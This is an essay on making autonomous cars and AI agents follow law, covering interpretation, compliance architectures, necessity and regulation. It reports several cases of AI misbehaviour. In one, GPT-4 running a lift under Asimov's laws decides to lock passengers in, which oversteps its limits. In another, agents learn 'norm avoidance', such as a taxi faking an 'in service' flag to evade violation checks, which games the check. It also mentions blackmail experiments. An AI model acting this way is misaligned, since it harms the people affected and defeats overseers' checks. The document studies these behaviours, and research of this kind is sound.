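Under any reading that lets the car pass, crossing must still be safe and necessary. The car can often avoid choosing between the readings by waiting a few seconds. Either the cyclist rides on and all four readings require the car to stay behind him, or he gets off and all four let it pass. The marking also prohibits stopping, but the exception for vehicles that cannot continue plausibly covers a short wait. Waiting is like one of Sunstein's agreements, since engineers with different theories of interpretation could all approve it.

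### Four methods for a machine

The simplest method is a threshold that the designer fixes in advance. The program might count a cyclist as stationary after five seconds below 0.5 mph, or as soon as he gets off. Anyone can predict what the car will do and check afterwards whether it did. But the threshold will misclassify some people, such as a cyclist who waits six seconds for a gust of wind to pass.

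A second method retrieves similar decided cases. Suppose the program compares three features: whether the vehicle is moving, whether it will soon move off, and whether other traffic is blocking its way. The paused cyclist matches the parked van on the first and third features, and the queuing car on the first two. The two precedents tie, so the result depends on the weights someone gave the features. Retrieval is also poorly suited to sharp limits. A 12 mph cyclist is very similar to a 10 mph cyclist, and a program relying on similarity alone might let the car pass both.

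Researchers at the University of Washington have tried to find the relevant features by asking people. According to Caputo, they took cases from an online legal advice forum and asked legal experts which facts, such as a user's age, would change their view of how an AI system should respond. A language model then generated variants of the cases that differed in those facts, and members of the public judged the responses. Caputo objects that having experts choose the features excludes other people's views of what matters, and notes that nobody had yet used the collection to train a model.

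A program can also apply *canons of interpretation*, the rules of thumb that judges use for reading statutes. Under one canon, judges should not supply cases that the text omits, so the program would not invent an exception for cyclists at 12 mph. But canons can conflict. Giving general words their general meaning makes "stationary vehicle" include the paused cyclist, while reading the list of exceptions as a whole suggests that (b) should not undermine the speed limit in (f). Hart thought canons could reduce uncertainty but never eliminate it, because they also use general words that need interpreting.

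The last method has a language model reason from principles. In Constitutional AI, a training method developed by Anthropic, people write a list of principles, and a model uses them to criticise and compare responses. The preferred responses then guide further training. Caputo likens a model's initial training on large amounts of text to Dworkin's test of fit, and the later training on principles to justification. The comparison is loose, as Caputo partly acknowledges, because Hercules rejects interpretations that state no principle of justice, whereas a model in initial training learns whatever patterns the text contains. The more useful suggestion is to add higher-order principles for resolving conflicts between the others, for example by giving majority opinion less weight where basic rights are at stake.

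In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) give an example of how badly this can go without such guidance. They told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm through inaction. A passenger had mentioned that a deadly virus had caused a lockdown, and when a couple who seemed unaware of the lockdown asked for the lobby, the model decided to lock them in.

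Caputo (2024), in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, proposes combining principles with cases. Members of the public would choose a principle such as fairness, a language model would generate situations where it might apply, and the people who chose the principle would mark the applications that match what they meant. Where people who chose different principles agree on a case, developers could record an incompletely theorized agreement. Caputo presents this as an untested idea and identifies a serious problem. Models tend to produce typical examples from the core of a word's meaning, but the method needs borderline examples from the penumbra.

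### How consistently models interpret rules

He and his colleagues tested how often models disagree about what a rule requires. They rewrote 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude as plain rules, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." Five openly available models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, the models' judgements were split in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, one about equal treatment and one about wanting only humanity's benefit, they were split in more than 85%.

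To measure the size of a disagreement, the team used *entropy*:

*D* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of judges who give a particular answer, and the sum runs over the possible answers. With five judges answering yes or no, unanimity gives 0, a four-to-one split gives 0.72 and a three-to-two split gives 0.97.

The team then took the five rules with the most disagreement and had the same models judge 5,000 conversations under 13 conditions. In one, the models received no guidance on interpretation. In the other twelve, the prompt included a strategy to follow, such as reading the rule narrowly, reading it broadly or applying one of ten canons. Disagreement was highest, or close to it, without guidance. Many strategies made judgments more consistent for some rules, but only a few did so for others.

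He and colleagues argue that restricting the permitted strategies should reduce disagreement because fewer readings remain. Disagreement does fall on average in their results, but a restriction can also increase it. For example, if twelve interpreters split nine to three, the entropy is 0.81 bits. If a restriction removes six of the majority, the rest split three to three and the entropy rises to 1 bit.

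Rewriting the rules had a larger effect. In this experiment, one model played all twelve interpreters, and a smaller model revised five rules they had disagreed on. Entropy on the rule about threats to humanity fell from 0.413 to 0.033. On a rule about torture and slavery it fell from 0.265 to 0.027, but the wording changed from "must discourage and oppose" to "must not promote or condone". Most of the seven people who reviewed the selected revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, but a lawyer might see one, because a response that ignores the subject of torture satisfies the new rule and arguably breaks the old one. That weaker requirement may explain why the interpreters agreed more.

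The team acknowledges that consistency does not guarantee that a rule still does what its author wanted. It also chose the twelve strategies by its own judgment and used only chatbot conversations. Even so, a car maker could use the method to find penumbras. If the twelve strategies give different answers about the paused cyclist, a lawyer should look at the case. Matching answers would be weaker evidence that a case is in the core, since the models may all make the same mistake.

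Other research has compared models with human interpreters, partly because an American federal judge, Kevin Newsom, suggested in 2024 that courts might consult models about the ordinary meaning of words. Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* found that models' answers depended heavily on the question's wording and the model used. *Not Ready for the Bench* (2025), by Purushothama, Min and colleagues, reported similar instability and only weak to moderate correlation with people's judgments. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues warn in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* that the way companies build chatbots makes them easy for legal interpreters to misuse.

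In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A sympathetic portrayal of the defendant influenced the judges, but precedent did not. GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of the portrayal, so Posner and Saran consider it a formalist. By contrast, the models that He and colleagues tested mostly leaned towards broad readings. The tasks may explain the difference, because precedent gives a model something definite to follow, while "minimize threats to humanity" is easy to read broadly. A formalist model would reliably handle the case of the cyclist at 12 mph, but it might overtake him when he paused.

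Developers have since replaced the models in these studies, so the results do not show how current models would perform. A maker that wants a model to interpret traffic rules should repeat the tests with the model and prompts it will use, including several phrasings of each question.

### Fixing a meaning without authority

The engineer who writes "five seconds" lacks the legal authority that Hart's judge has to settle what "stationary" covers. If a firm has 100,000 cars and each meets ten paused cyclists a year, that number would settle a million encounters a year, and the critic says the firm has in effect legislated. Kolt and colleagues base much of their case for aligning AI systems with law on the public accountability of lawmaking, and complain that companies often choose their own alignment rules opaquely and with little public scrutiny. Some of that opacity returns if the company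 also decides what the law's vague terms mean. They add that AI constitutions lack the drafting records that help courts resolve ambiguities in statutes.

One reply is that every driver must interpret the white-line rule to follow it, and nobody thinks this makes drivers lawmakers. Their interpretations are provisional because a court can reject them. A maker could make its interpretations provisional too by publishing each one with its reasons and examples of the cases it decides. Cyclists' groups could then object, the regulator could require a different number, and a court ruling would replace the maker's interpretation. An update could correct the whole fleet within days, whereas human drivers might take years to change a habit.

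This answers the objection that the company is making law, provided that someone outside the company can force a correction. Courts will rarely examine the five-second rule unless it contributes to a crash, and a firm that sells quick journeys has a reason to prefer three seconds. The regulator should therefore approve any interpretation that affects other people's safety before the cars use it, as with the probability threshold for the cyclist's speed.

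Publication also works better for some methods than for others. Anyone can read and dispute a threshold, a list of precedents or an instruction to apply a canon. If a language model interprets the rule, publishing the model's principles reveals little about how it will apply them. The maker would also have to publish many of the model's decisions, and do so again whenever it changed the model.

Until somebody with authority has ruled, the car can do what all the plausible readings permit. For the paused cyclist, that means waiting a few seconds. The car can't rely on this when waiting is itself dangerous, for example because a lorry behind it is failing to brake.

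## Turning legal conclusions into actions

Suppose the car's reasoner has concluded that crossing the line is unlawful. Other software controls the steering, and the designer has to decide how tightly the legal conclusion constrains it. From strictest to loosest, the main options are:

- *Regimentation*: the designer builds the machine so that it cannot perform the unlawful action.
- *Filtering*: a program deletes unlawful actions from the list before the machine chooses.
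- *Ranked objectives*: the machine compares actions by legality first, and by its other goals only where legality leaves a tie.
- *Penalties*: the machine subtracts a cost for each breach from whatever the action gains.
- *Instruction or training*: a language model reads or learns legal text, and its own output determines what happens.

### Removing the option

A shopping agent that has no access to its user's savings account cannot spend the savings, whatever it concludes about its authority. A car's steering could similarly lock at every solid white line. The lock would prevent unlawful overtaking, but it would also prevent the crossings allowed by all eight exceptions, including a swerve to avoid an accident.

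*Shields* are more selective. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) describes earlier work in which researchers computed a shield from temporal-logic rules and a simplified model of the environment. The shield keeps the machine out of states that break those rules. Neufeld thinks temporal logic suits simple safety limits better than it suits law, because somebody has to turn every legal definition and exception into a constraint by hand and may make mistakes. Regimentation therefore works best for prohibitions that have no exceptions, or whose exceptions can wait until a person unlocks the action.

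### The normative supervisor

In 2021 Neufeld and three colleagues introduced a filter called the *normative supervisor*. It works alongside an agent trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually learns which actions earn the most. In variant B, with the cyclist riding at 12 mph, the supervisor would work like this:

1. A labelling function turns the car's surroundings into facts: `solid_line`, `passing_cycle`, `safe` and `necessary`.
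2. A translator combines these facts with the norms, written in defeasible deontic logic. It adds constraints stating that the car can take only one action at a time, so a duty to take one action rules out the others.
3. A theorem prover called SPINdle derives which actions the norms require or prohibit.
4. The supervisor deletes the prohibited actions. Crossing disappears, while following the cyclist and dropping back remain. The car takes whichever of these it has learned to value more.
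5. If no action remains, a "lesser evil" module scores every action by how much of the set of norms it violates, and the supervisor recommends only those with the lowest score.

The fifth step matters if, for example, the car has crossed the white line unlawfully and another driver has filled the gap behind the cyclist. Staying out breaches the white-line rule, and forcing a way back in would be careless driving, so the result depends on how the breaches are scored. The designer needs to record how serious each breach is, because a score that only counted breaches would treat two minor parking offences as worse than one act of dangerous driving.

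A filter also acts late. Neufeld imagines a car whose route includes a private road it may not enter. The supervisor removes "proceed" only when the car reaches the entrance, so the car has to turn back, although it could have chosen a lawful route at the start.

### Penalties and rankings

To plan ahead, the machine has to take future breaches into account when it evaluates its present options. It can do this with a penalty or a ranking.

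Suppose crossing the line saves 12 units of delay. With a penalty of 10 for the breach, crossing gains 2 units overall and the car crosses. With a penalty of 15, crossing loses 3 units and the car stays. Under a ranking that puts law before delay, the car stays because staying involves no breach. If the cyclist is starting up a long hill and crossing would save 20 units, the car crosses under either penalty but still stays under the ranking.

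| Method | Crossing saves 12 | Crossing saves 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 10 | Crosses | Crosses |
| Penalty of 15 | Stays | Crosses |
| Law ranked first | Stays | Stays |

These penalties apply to every breach, whether or not the police would detect it. The car therefore gains nothing by looking for roads without cameras, but it will still break the law if the saving outweighs the penalty.

Neufeld trains agents in both ways. Each agent keeps two estimates for every action *a* in every situation *s*: *Q*ₓ(*s*, *a*), the reward it expects from then on, and *Q*ₙ(*s*, *a*), the total penalties it expects. The weighted agent picks the action with the highest value of

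*Q*ₓ(*s*, *a*) + *w* × *Q*ₙ(*s*, *a*)

where *w* is a positive weight. The ranked agent finds the actions with the best *Q*ₙ and then picks the one among them with the best *Q*ₓ.

Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which strategies violate the norms least. Multiplying every penalty by ten also multiplies every total by ten, so their order stays the same. Any penalty therefore works for the ranked agent. The weighted agent still depends on *w*, because a penalty of 1 with a weight of 15 has the same effect as a penalty of 15 with a weight of 1. Neufeld cites a proof that a large enough weight exists under certain conditions, but someone still has to find it.

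Alcaraz advises against penalties because, if the possible reward has no upper limit, a large enough reward could outweigh any fixed penalty. Multiplying the reward by zero after a breach does not work either. A breach would improve a reward of −5 by raising it to 0, and a second breach would carry no further penalty.

Rankings have the opposite problem, because even a tiny chance of a breach outweighs any benefit. Suppose passing the broken-down van carries a 0.2% chance of a breach, and waiting behind it carries none. A car that ranks law first with no tolerance waits indefinitely. Alcaraz describes a version with a threshold, in which the agent discards actions whose expected breaches exceed the threshold and picks the most rewarding of the rest. If every action exceeds it, the agent keeps those with the fewest expected breaches. With a threshold of 0.5%, the car passes the van. Alcaraz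 considers the choice of threshold arbitrary. For a British car, the regulator could approve the threshold, as with the one for the cyclist's speed.

### When two duties conflict

Suppose again that the council orders all traffic into the right-hand lane while Schedule 9 requires it to stay left of the solid line, and that no exception or conflict rule resolves this. Driving in either lane then breaches one of the two requirements.

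- A regimented car that can enter neither lane stops, which the marking also prohibits.
- A filter deletes both options. If the fallback gives them equal scores, the car's other goals decide.
- With penalties, the answer can depend on how much of a hurry the passenger is in. Let the penalty be 15 for breaching Schedule 9 and 10 for breaching the order. If the left-hand lane adds 12 units of delay, it costs 22 in total and the car goes right. If it adds only 3, it costs 13 and the car goes left.
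- A ranking of law above delay finds one breach on each side, so delay breaks the tie and the car takes the faster lane.

To resolve a conflict between laws, the designer has to rank the duties against each other. Hatschka and colleagues do this with *levels* and *weights*. A duty at a higher level prevails over any number of duties below it. Within a level the weights add up, so three duties with a weight of 1 together equal one with a weight of 3. A designer could put all legal duties above avoiding delay, then use levels and weights to rank the legal duties among themselves.

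If the specification gives the council's order priority, Neufeld's training method treats using the right-hand lane as full compliance and imposes no penalty. Neufeld thinks this is right when the agent did not cause the conflict, as when a parent speeds to hospital with a dying child. The method is less suitable when the agent caused the conflict. For example, a sales agent that promised the same van to two buyers would get no penalty for breaking the lower-ranked promise, so it would not learn to avoid making both promises.

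Duties that arise after a breach cause a similar difficulty. Suppose the car can stay, cross with its signal on, or cross without signalling. The duty to stay prohibits both kinds of crossing, and in Neufeld's encoding that prohibition defeats the rule that the car must signal if it crosses. Both crossings then incur the same penalty, so the car never learns that signalling is better.

### A duty of benevolence in Pac-Man

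Neufeld tested these methods on a small version of Pac-Man, a video game whose title character moves through a maze, eating pellets and avoiding ghosts. After eating a special pellet, Pac-Man can eat the ghosts. Neufeld's maze had 15 squares and one ghost. Winning added 500 points, losing subtracted 500, and eating the ghost added 200.

One norm required Pac-Man to be benevolent. Another stated that eating a person counts as not being benevolent, and a third that eating the blue ghost counts as eating a person. The theorem prover had to combine these norms to conclude that eating the blue ghost was prohibited. During training, an agent received a penalty whenever the supervisor could prove that its action was prohibited. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games, with or without the supervisor filtering its moves.

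| What the agent learned from | Filter during test | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Reward and norms | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Game reward only | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Reward and norms | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The weighted and ranked agents learned the same strategy, so their results were identical. Training alone reduced the breaches by about five-sixths. The filter alone prevented them all but ruined the score, because the agent had learned a strategy that depended on moves the filter blocked. Combining the two worked best, with a single breach that happened when Pac-Man collided with the ghost just as he ate the special pellet.

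The agent that was free to eat ghosts scored slightly lower than the restricted agent, probably because of chance or incomplete training. It could use every strategy available to the restricted agent, so with perfect training it would score at least as high on average. The results therefore do not show that obeying the norms improves play.

A larger maze with two ghosts had too many situations to list, so the agents estimated values from features of each situation. The agent trained only on game reward ate about 1.67 ghosts per game. This average fell to 0.034 with a weighted penalty in training, 0.043 with the filter alone, and 0.021 with both. The ranked agent stood still at its starting point, where it could not break any norm. A car that ranked law first with no tolerance might never leave its parking space.

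Neufeld then gave Pac-Man permission to eat the blue ghost but not the orange one. The weighted agent continued to avoid both, because its features recorded only how many ghosts were nearby, not their colour. Once Neufeld added colour to the features, the agent ate blue ghosts again. An agent cannot learn an exception that depends on something its features do not record. For example, a car whose features include "slow vehicle ahead" but not "bicycle" could not learn exception (f).

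Hatschka and colleagues replaced the original supervisor with their own program and ran it on the larger game. When the norms prohibited eating either ghost, Pac-Man ate 0.031 ghosts per game, compared with 0.043 under the original supervisor, and the average running time fell from 10.1 to 6.7 seconds. When the norms protected only the blue ghost, he ate fewer blue ghosts but won 90.6% of games instead of 94%. Hatschka and colleagues think this is probably because their program would have Pac-Man lose a game rather than eat the protected ghost.

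### The Pinocchio pipeline

Alcaraz uses the same approach of separate estimates for reward and violations, but replaces the supervisor with a debate between models of the people affected. Alcaraz calls these models *avatars* and names the system π-NoCCHIO, after the puppet and the cricket who advises him. In Alcaraz's example, an automated taxi must not stop on the road:

1. The taxi acts, and the software describes the resulting situation as a set of facts.
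2. If the taxi has stopped on the road, the avatars contribute arguments about whether the norm applies. The taxi company's avatar argues that taxis may stop, unless they are out of service. The avatar for law enforcement replies that this exception does not cover high-speed roads or places with a parking space nearby.
3. The program accepts every argument that nothing attacks, and every argument whose attackers all lose to arguments it has already accepted.
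4. If the norm is among the accepted arguments, the program reports a violation. Otherwise it reports none.
5. The taxi updates its estimates of reward and violations.

Because the program judges the outcome of an action, the avatars do not have to reason about what might have happened. But the judging stage comes too late to prevent a breach, so the taxi should learn in a simulator.

If two arguments defeat each other, the program uses a ranking of the stakeholders. If the ranking does not break the tie, the program treats the norm as not applying. For safety rules, a designer should reverse this default so that a tied norm applies. A positivist would object that a taxi company cannot create an exception to traffic law, and would accept the company's argument only if a statute or judgment supported it.

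Alcaraz found that agents of this kind can practise *norm avoidance*, getting around a norm instead of obeying it. For example, a taxi might learn to mark itself "in service" whenever it was convenient to stop. The program would report no violation, so neither a ranking nor a penalty would discourage the trick. Alcaraz proposes ways to limit the problem, but they have to block the trick without blocking legitimate uses of an exception.

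Another part of the pipeline extracts exceptions from records of behaviour, so a designer doesn't have to write them all by hand. Lawyers should check the results, because a breach that most drivers commit could look like an exception in the data.

### Keeping the rules in a separate adviser

All these methods change what the machine does or learns. By contrast, the Rules of the Road Adviser, the Highway Code program that Collenette and colleagues published in 2022, only labels actions "must" or "should" and leaves the decision to the car.

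Collenette and colleagues tested the adviser with simulated cars that had to pass a traffic light, overtake a slow vehicle and turn right across traffic. The "reactive" car followed all the advice and completed each test safely. The "morally bankrupt" car followed only the advice labelled "must". It obeyed the traffic light, but it stayed in the overtaking lane after passing the slow vehicle, and it turned right in front of oncoming traffic.

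Collenette and colleagues describe this car's driving as strictly legal, but they also say it broke the duties to drive with care and with consideration for others. The adviser labels both duties "must", so the description seems too generous. The car could not work out what consideration required at a junction, and labelling a duty "must" has little effect if the planner cannot translate it into movements.

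Rules are easier to amend when they are separate from the planner. If ministers raised the limit for passing a cyclist to 12 mph, the car's maker could change one rule in the adviser. A car arriving in France could load French rules. An agent that has learned the law through penalties would normally need more training after each amendment.

Separation also helps auditors. They can use a log of the car's reports and the adviser's replies to tell whether the car broke a rule because it misjudged the situation or because it ignored the advice, and the maker need not reveal its source code. Collenette and colleagues suggest also proving mathematically that the controller never ignores a "must". The car would then be certain to follow the rules, provided that the rules and its reports were correct. The adviser answered a test query in about a thousandth of a second, so speed is not an obstacle.

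### Legal text for language models

A software agent built on a language model can read the law directly. The developer can put the relevant provisions in the *prompt*, the text the model receives with each task, or train the model on legal material. The agent can also search a legal database before it acts, which is called *retrieval*.

Rules in a prompt or database are easy to amend and inspect, but the agent has to find the right provision as well as apply it. A search for "overtaking a cyclist on a solid line" might return only rule 129, which leaves out some of the exceptions in Schedule 9. Training a model on the rules avoids the search but makes them harder to amend. If the 10 mph limit changed, the model would still have learned the old number from many older documents.

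Prompt instructions helped only partly in Anthropic's blackmail experiments and in the interpretation tests by He and colleagues. Neither study measured how often an agent acts lawfully after reading a statute.

Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, argues for training. He says that earlier writers mostly treated law as an umpire, which calls a foul when an AI system misbehaves. He argues that law can also be a coach, a source of worked solutions that a system can learn from the bottom up. Statutes state general principles, cases apply them to particular facts, and lawyers have established methods for extending both to new situations.

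In Boeglin's example, a user asks an assistant for the best hotel room in Speedway, Indiana, on the day of the Indianapolis 500. The top-rated hotel with a free room charges $1,000, and an equally good one in neighbouring Indianapolis is much cheaper. Contract law has methods for working out what the user meant from past bookings and ordinary commercial practice. Under the duty of loyalty in agency law, the assistant should not choose a worse room because it earns the developer a higher commission. Criminal law prohibits blackmailing the hotelier for a discount, even if the user would not mind. The law does not currently treat AI systems as agents or prosecute them for crimes, but the assistant can still learn from rules that do not bind it.

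Boeglin points out that *supervised learning*, which trains a model on examples of good answers, requires people to agree on what a good answer is. Decided cases could supply some of that agreement, with the facts as the question and the court's decision and reasons as the answer. But cases that reach court are unusually difficult or bitterly disputed, so a model trained mainly on them might treat clear rules as more doubtful than they are.

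Because neither instructions nor training guarantees lawful behaviour, a developer can also add a stricter control outside the model. For example, the model might propose a purchase, and a separate program would block the payment if the price exceeded the user's limit.

### How the designs fit theories of obligation

The separate adviser fits positivism well. It reports what the rules require and leaves open whether to comply, just as positivists separate whether a law is valid from whether to obey it.

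Filtering comes closest to Raz's exclusionary reasons, because the time saved plays no part in the legal check. But a filter excludes everything that the rules and their exceptions do not mention, such as a passenger's sudden illness, while Raz's reasons exclude only certain considerations. A ranking usually produces the same behaviour as a filter, but it does so by giving the law unlimited weight rather than by excluding other reasons.

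An agent trained with penalties resembles Holmes's bad man in that both will break a rule if the gain is large enough. The analogy is limited because the bad man predicts what a court will do to him, whereas the agent receives penalties during training for every breach the software detects, and usually none afterwards. Training is therefore more like forming a habit than deterring a criminal.

Regimentation does not fit any of these accounts, because they all concern agents who could break the rule. A car whose steering is locked to prevent it from crossing the line stays on its side because it cannot do otherwise, like a train on rails.

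Boeglin says that words like "learning" and "understanding" in his article do not imply that an AI system has a state of mind. He does not claim that training on case law gives a model Hart's internal point of view.

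## Deciding when to depart from a rule

A car that puts the law before its other goals will sometimes obey it when doing so serves no purpose. Suppose a fault leaves a traffic light stuck on red at an empty junction. A human driver waits for several minutes and then creeps across, which most people would think sensible, but the car waits until an engineer fixes the light.

Someone who defends a human driver for departing from a traffic rule might mean that the law contains an exception for that case, that a general defence such as necessity applies, or only that people tolerate it. A designer has to distinguish these justifications because a car that relies on tolerance breaks the law, unlike one that uses an exception.

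### Exceptions, defences and tolerance

Californian police stopped a Google car for driving too slowly. The rule against holding up traffic has a written exception for low speeds that safety requires, so Prakken denies that the car followed the law too strictly. If safety did not require the low speed, the car broke the rule, and if safety did require it, the exception applied. Prakken later wrote, in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, that the police held the car to be in violation. The police department's own account from November 2015 was milder. The officer spoke to the operators about impeding traffic and issued no ticket.

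Dutch law has a much broader exception. Article 5 of the Dutch road traffic act forbids anyone to cause danger or impede traffic. Prakken reads it as an implicit exception to the more detailed traffic rules whenever following them would have either effect. Article 5 prevails because it is in a statute, which ranks above the regulation containing the detailed rules.

English courts recognise a narrow form of necessity, called duress of circumstances, as a general defence, meaning one that isn't attached to any one rule. In *R v Martin* (1989), a man drove while disqualified because his wife was threatening to kill herself if he didn't. The Court of Appeal held that the jury should have considered whether what he reasonably believed about the situation gave him good cause to fear death or serious injury, and whether a sober person of reasonable firmness would have done the same. The second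 question makes the defence look like an excuse for giving way under pressure. A car feels no pressure, so its designer can't simply copy the test into the program.

Prakken's example of tolerated illegality is keeping pace with a queue of cars moving slightly over the speed limit. Published national guidance for British police suggests that officers start issuing penalties at 10% plus 2 mph above the limit, which is 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. The limit is still 30, and an officer may enforce it at 31. A legal realist might call 35 the working limit, but a manufacturer that set its cars to cruise at 34 would use up, on every journey, a margin that allows for inaccurate instruments and momentary lapses.

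Prakken argues that legal and social exceptions pose the same reasoning problem, since in both cases the machine has to decide whether its conduct fits an exception. The reasoning does seem to be the same, but the machine still has to log conduct under a legal exception as permitted and conduct under a social exception as a breach.

The same manoeuvre can also be illegal in one country and lawful in another. Prakken classes passing a stationary vehicle as illegal but acceptable when the law forbids changing lanes and there is no oncoming traffic. On the British white-line road, exception (b) makes this lawful if it is safe and necessary.

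### Rule-guided machines

Prakken calls a machine's behaviour rule-guided rather than rule-governed because social conventions, the machine's goals and common sense sometimes override the legal rules, as they do in cases like the speeding queue.

Traffic law leaves a car many lawful ways to reach its destination, and something else has to choose between them. To that extent, the duty car is already rule-guided. Prakken's claim that convention or common sense may override a rule that applies is contested. Prakken gives no test for when they may do so, and without one the design is close to the penalty car, which breaks any rule if the gain is large enough. Prakken does add that even a rule-guided machine needs a specification of what the law requires, so that it can at least detect when it is departing from the law.

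### An ambulance behind a red light

Suppose a car is first in line at a red light, in a single lane with railings on the left and a traffic island on the right. An ambulance stops behind it with its siren on. The ambulance could get through if the car moved three metres past the stop line and pulled in to the left. The car detects no pedestrians and no crossing traffic, and the light will change in about 30 seconds.

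British law gives the ambulance more freedom than the car. Under the 2016 signs regulations, an emergency vehicle may pass a red light if stopping would be likely to hinder its work, provided that it endangers nobody. Drivers who make way for one have no matching exception. Under Rule 219 of the Highway Code, they should let emergency vehicles pass "while complying with all traffic signs". A constable directing traffic could wave the car forward, but an ambulance crew has no power to do so.

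A source-based reader therefore keeps the car behind the line. Court decisions are also sources, so this reader has to consider the defence of duress of circumstances, but it looks weak because a siren shows only that the crew is in a hurry. That is far from good cause to fear that somebody will die unless this car moves.

In *Buckoke v Greater London Council* (1971), Lord Denning imagined a fire engine at a red light, within sight of a burning house where a man was trapped upstairs. The regulations then had no exception for fire engines. Denning accepted that the driver would commit an offence by crossing, but said he should be congratulated rather than prosecuted. Later regulations added the exception, making lawful what officials had previously only tolerated.

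A purposive reader would ask what the red light is for. If it is meant to protect crossing traffic and pedestrians, rolling three metres into an empty junction doesn't undermine that purpose, and the exception for ambulances shows that the rule-maker cared about speed in emergencies. But the same exception shows that the rule-maker considered who may cross on red and chose only trained drivers in vehicles with sirens. The case for obeying the light seems stronger, because the words of the rule are clear and the light is about to change.

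A natural lawyer has no reason to call this rule void or defective, since it is just, but must still decide whether to follow it in a case that it fits badly. Aquinas discussed a besieged city whose law keeps the gates shut. He thought the guards should open the gates if the enemy is chasing some of the defenders back to the city, because the lawmaker would have wanted it. But he allowed this only when the danger is too sudden to consult those in authority, who should otherwise decide. A natural lawyer would move the car for a patient who was visibly dying and had no other way through. With 30 seconds to wait and no information about the patient, the answer is less clear.

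The answer may also differ for a fleet. Suppose one such ambulance in a hundred is on its way to a cardiac arrest, and a 30-second delay lowers that patient's chance of survival by five percentage points. One car's wait then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a death, which is far too small to support a defence of necessity. A fleet that delays 10,000 such ambulances a year would cause about five deaths. If moving over the line would do less harm than that, the maker has good reason to ask ministers for a narrow exception like the one fire engines got, but not good reason to write one itself.

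### What legislators demand

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle drives legally if its risk of committing infractions is acceptably low. This test allows for mistakes but hardly for a policy of breaking a rule, because a car that follows such a policy, such as cruising at 33 mph in every 30 mph zone, is certain to commit an infraction.

Section 44 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines an infraction as anything that would be an offence, or would make somebody liable to a penalty charge, if a person had been in control. Officials must assume that nobody can prove anything about that imaginary driver's mental state, which excludes offences that require proof of intent. The effect on the defence of necessity is uncertain, because duress of circumstances depends on what the driver believed and feared. The assumption may rule out the defence for machines, since nobody could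 prove the belief. But at an ordinary trial the prosecution must disprove duress once the defendant raises it, and it couldn't disprove the belief either.

A single infraction allows the minister to suspend a vehicle's authorisation but does not require it. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024), regulators will consider how and why the vehicle committed the infraction and whether a sanction is appropriate. The Act therefore leaves room to tolerate an infraction, but a public official makes that decision afterwards.

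The government has also drafted ten principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely, in the Department for Transport's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), which opened on 17 June. Principle 1 is that self-driving vehicles should follow traffic laws and the Highway Code, with no exception for breaches that people tolerate. Under Principle 10, makers who use data about human drivers should use data from drivers who are unimpaired and attentive and who "follow traffic rules", which would rule out the speeding queue as a model. Principle 8 covers responding safely to instructions from the emergency services. If the ambulance crew signalled to the car to cross the stop line, Principles 1 and 8 would conflict, and the draft doesn't rank them.

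The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. CMS expects the Act to be fully in operation in the second half of 2027. The industry body techUK wants regulators to judge behaviour proportionately and in context. Its *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* shows that in October 2026 the department still had to analyse the responses and Parliament had yet to approve the final statement. Ministers cannot authorise any vehicle until both steps are complete.

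German law deals directly with a car that cannot go on lawfully. Under section 1e of the German road traffic act, in force since July 2021, a vehicle with an autonomous driving function must be able to do the following if it could continue only by breaking traffic law:

1. It puts itself into a minimal-risk condition, which normally means stopping in the safest place available with its hazard lights on.
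2. It proposes manoeuvres for continuing to its *technical supervisor*, a human who can oversee it remotely, and sends the data needed to judge them.
3. The supervisor decides whether to approve a manoeuvre.
4. The vehicle checks the manoeuvre and refuses it if it would endanger anyone.

A car facing a light stuck on red could use this procedure, because it can wait while a supervisor reviews the data and decides. If the car had to break a rule to make way for an ambulance, the ambulance would probably have gone before the supervisor had looked at the data. The procedure resembles Aquinas's account, in which people refer such decisions to those in authority, but it lacks his exception for dangers too sudden to refer.

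The first worldwide rules for automated driving are less specific on this point. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that a United Nations forum adopted them on 24 June 2026 and that an official expected them to take effect in January 2027. Manufacturers must show through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads that their systems follow traffic rules (UN News, 2026). Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* adds that the systems cannot rely on software that modifies itself by learning in real time. A car therefore couldn't learn the local habit of speeding while driving, but its maker could still train it to speed before release.

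### Departure as a duty at sea

Ships have long had a rule about departing from the rules. The international collision regulations of 1972 require a power-driven vessel to keep out of the way of another that is crossing from its right, and the other vessel to hold its course and speed. If three ships converge so that the middle one must give way to the ship on its right and hold its course and speed for the ship on its left, it can't meet both requirements.

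Rule 2 covers such cases by requiring mariners to take into account special circumstances that may make "a departure from these Rules necessary to avoid immediate danger". Under the same rule, following the other rules doesn't excuse neglect of a precaution that good seamanship or the circumstances required. Mariners could therefore be at fault for holding their course into an avoidable collision.

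A departure under Rule 2 complies with the regulations taken as a whole, so it belongs with the written exceptions. Exception (d) to the white-line rule, for avoiding an accident, is a narrower version of the same thing. Neither permits rule-guided behaviour in general. Rule 2 allows a departure only to avoid immediate danger, so a ship can't use it to save fuel. Rule 2 is still hard to program because "special circumstances" is such an open term.

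### A rolling stop and a stopped bus

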